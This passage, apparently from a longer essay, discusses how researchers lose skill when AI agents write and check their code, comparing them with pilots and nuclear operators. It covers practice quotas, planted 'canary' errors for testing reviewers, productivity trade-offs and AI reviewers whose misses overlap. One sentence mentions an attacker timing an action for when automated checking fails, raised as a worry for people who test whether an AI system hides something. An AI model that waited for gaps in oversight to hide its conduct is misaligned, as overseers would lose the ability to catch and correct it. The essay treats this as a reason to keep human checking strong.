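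This is a prediction, since nobody has tested experienced AI researchers. The pilots' results were also less clear-cut than the slogan suggests, because Casner's pilots had trouble with their speed as well as with navigation. They also never navigated by beacon, whereas researchers judge results every day. How much skill researchers lose should depend on whether they work out for themselves why an experiment failed or ask an agent and read its answer.

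Researchers who wrote code for years before agents arrived resemble Casner's pilots. Those who start with agents are more like the Air France copilots, who went straight from flying school to aircraft with stall protection. This gives employers more reason to worry about beginners than about experienced staff. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if people hand research tasks entirely to AI, they will eventually stop producing human experts. It recommends that trainees run experiments and reproduce known results by hand, even when a model has already predicted the outcome.

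*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests software that tracks what junior staff can do and assigns them slightly harder tasks. Agents would supply templates at first and withdraw them as the person improves. Engelhardt, who teaches physics at Francis Marion University, has students write a 15-line simulation themselves, watch it go wrong when the time step is too large, and write it again in a quiz without AI. They move on to ready-made routines and agents only after that. He calls this approach a bet, and points out that pilots had much more training than this and their skills still decayed.

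### Hours, licences and standards

Requiring researchers to write code unaided for, say, ten hours a month would have the same flaw as a quota of hand-flying hours. An hour spent retyping standard code would count as much as an hour spent finding out why an experiment failed. The FAA objects to hour quotas even for pilots, whose work changes far less than researchers' does.

US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work a minimum number of hours and take regular tests. According to Gan and Gan, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every operator also takes an annual operating test. Gan and Gan think organizations that rely on human checkers could copy this structure if they set the minimum practice by how many errors people must be able to catch.

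Their measure of catching errors is the sensitivity index

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The false-alarm rate is there because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. A reviewer who catches half of the planted errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound analyses has a $d'$ of about 1.64. To catch 90% without more false alarms, the reviewer would need about 2.93.

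A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound analyses measures $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to tell those two reviewers apart but not to detect a small decline. At half an hour per analysis, the test would take each researcher 100 hours. A company could more realistically give each person a short test and pool the results, which would show whether the team's skill was declining but not which members' skill was.

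Licences and examiners depend on agreement about what good work looks like, which researchers have only in part. TinyFish points out in a company newsletter that aviation can measure loss of skill because everyone agrees on what a correct landing approach looks like. Researchers can agree that leaked data invalidate a test, but they often disagree about whether an experiment was worth running or its result worth pursuing. Planted errors can test researchers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

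Certification is also slow. The US requirement for full-stall training became binding on all airlines ten years after the crash that prompted much of it. Stalls didn't change in that time, but an exam that qualified researchers to supervise agents might test them on mistakes that newer agents don't make. A company can rewrite its own exercises every few months as agents improve, but a regulator with certified simulators probably can't.

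### Self-assessment, surprise and the price of practice

Researchers are probably at least as likely as pilots to misjudge how much their skills have declined, because nobody tests them without their tools. Such tests are also getting harder to arrange. Allamaraju reports that METR had to abandon a productivity study because developers increasingly refused to take part without AI.

If researchers were told before an exercise that one of ten datasets has a leak, they would not practice noticing that something is wrong, just as pilots do not in announced drills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors, called canaries, in agents' output. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could give them a break, a different task or retraining. Engelhardt gives students subtly wrong simulations and grades their diagnoses. He finds that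 real agent sessions are now the richest source of errors.

In Landman's study, varied practice helped pilots mainly in emergencies that resembled the practice. A company should therefore vary the errors it plants and add new kinds as agents change. It also needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that none ends up in a real result.

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could use in performance reviews. Researchers would then have a reason to avoid the exercises, just as pilots leave the autopilot on to keep their manual flying out of the flight data.

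Penalties for slowness could suppress practice even without surveillance. If a researcher works $s$ times faster with agents and spends a fraction $t$ of their time working by hand, the output they give up is

$$t\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

Working without agents for half a day a week takes up a tenth of a researcher's time. If agents make the researcher four times as productive, the median estimate among Anthropic's research staff in March, this reduces output by 7.5%. At twelve times, it reduces output by about 9%. The loss can never exceed 10%, however good the agents become. But a manager who counts merged code will see all of the loss and hardly any of the benefit.

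A reader of Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* similarly argued that agents give each developer an advantage over their peers, so nobody can stop using them without falling behind, even if everyone loses skill as a result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful checking and removing targets for output volume.

Practicing by hand is safer in research than in flying, where it may add a small risk to each flight. A researcher who diagnoses a fault by hand puts nobody at risk and can compare the answer with the agent's, whereas a pilot can't repeat the same landing to see whether the autopilot would have done it better.

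### Better agents, automated checking and obsolete skills

Some critics reject the comparison because agents, unlike autopilots, keep getting better, so agents may do well next year what researchers practise today because agents do it badly. Engelhardt replies that reliability is a track record, which a newly written program does not have. Scientists rightly trust a standard library routine without reading it because millions of users would have exposed its errors, whereas a simulation that an agent has just written has one user. This does not fully answer the objection, since people can build up a track record for the agent itself, as they do for a colleague whose programs are also new each time.

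Gan and Gan have a better answer, although it comes from a simulation with invented settings. With the best automated checker, the simulated organization catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and no longer finds it worthwhile to keep its staff in routine practice. When the checker fails, the staff at first catch only 21.5%. With the weakest checker, the organization catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% just after it fails.

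Averaged over a long period that includes both normal times and interruptions, the organization with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0%. So the objection is right when the average is what matters, as it is for most experiments, but not when errors are likely to coincide with an interruption. Gan and Gan give the example of an attacker who waits for an interruption, which is a concern for people who test whether an AI system is hiding something.

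A related argument is that another agent can do the checking, and the evidence for this is strong, particularly for code. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical analyses found faults that human reviewers had not raised, such as data loaded in reverse date order and reported results that did not match the code's output. One scientist quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) thought AI beat some very good human reviewers only at checking the code. Queen and colleagues gave some people an audit agent and others only the paper and its code. The share of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times higher for people with the agent.

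For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes earlier trials with other manuscripts, in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted. The errors differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that unaided people check better.

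But AI checkers tend to miss the same things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors. The 11 systems he ranked all missed the same seven out of 100 errors, whereas we calculate that they would all have missed only about one error in 6,500 if they had missed errors independently.

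In all seven of those, Litvak had deleted information that a careful reviewer would ask for. The leaked data in the invented example could go unnoticed in the same way, because a report that never mentions checking for leaks contains no false statement to catch. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, which somebody has to sort from the real errors.

Automated checking removes much of the reason to read code line by line, but someone still has to know what a report should have mentioned and be able to tell whether two checkers miss the same kinds of error.

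The old skill may also cease to matter. Another of Newport's readers asked whether Python programmers have lost a skill because they don't write assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. A second reader replied that agents do people's thinking for them instead of raising the level at which they think. Researchers still choose the problem and judge the result, so that reply is overstated. A clearer difference is that a compiler translates code by fixed rules that many people have tested, while an agent has to guess whatever the instructions leave open.

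In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani accepts that memorizing syntax is no longer worth the effort, but says somebody still has to understand the system when it fails, when the agent is confidently wrong, when the underlying software changes, and when the problem is unlike the ones AI has seen solved many times. Research by definition includes many problems of the last kind.

The history of earlier tools gives the objection some support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the few studies of lost skill against a large body of research on previous technologies that points the other way. Engelhardt cites three decades of studies which found that calculators do no harm, and often help, when teachers deliberately maintain pupils' number sense. Pupils could still estimate because schools went on teaching it, while few people needed to stay practised at long division.

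The equivalent for research would be to let syntax skills fade and keep practising the design of checks. That works only if people can learn to judge code without writing much of it, which Engelhardt lists as an open question. If they can't, they will still need to write some code by hand as training, even after nobody needs that code.
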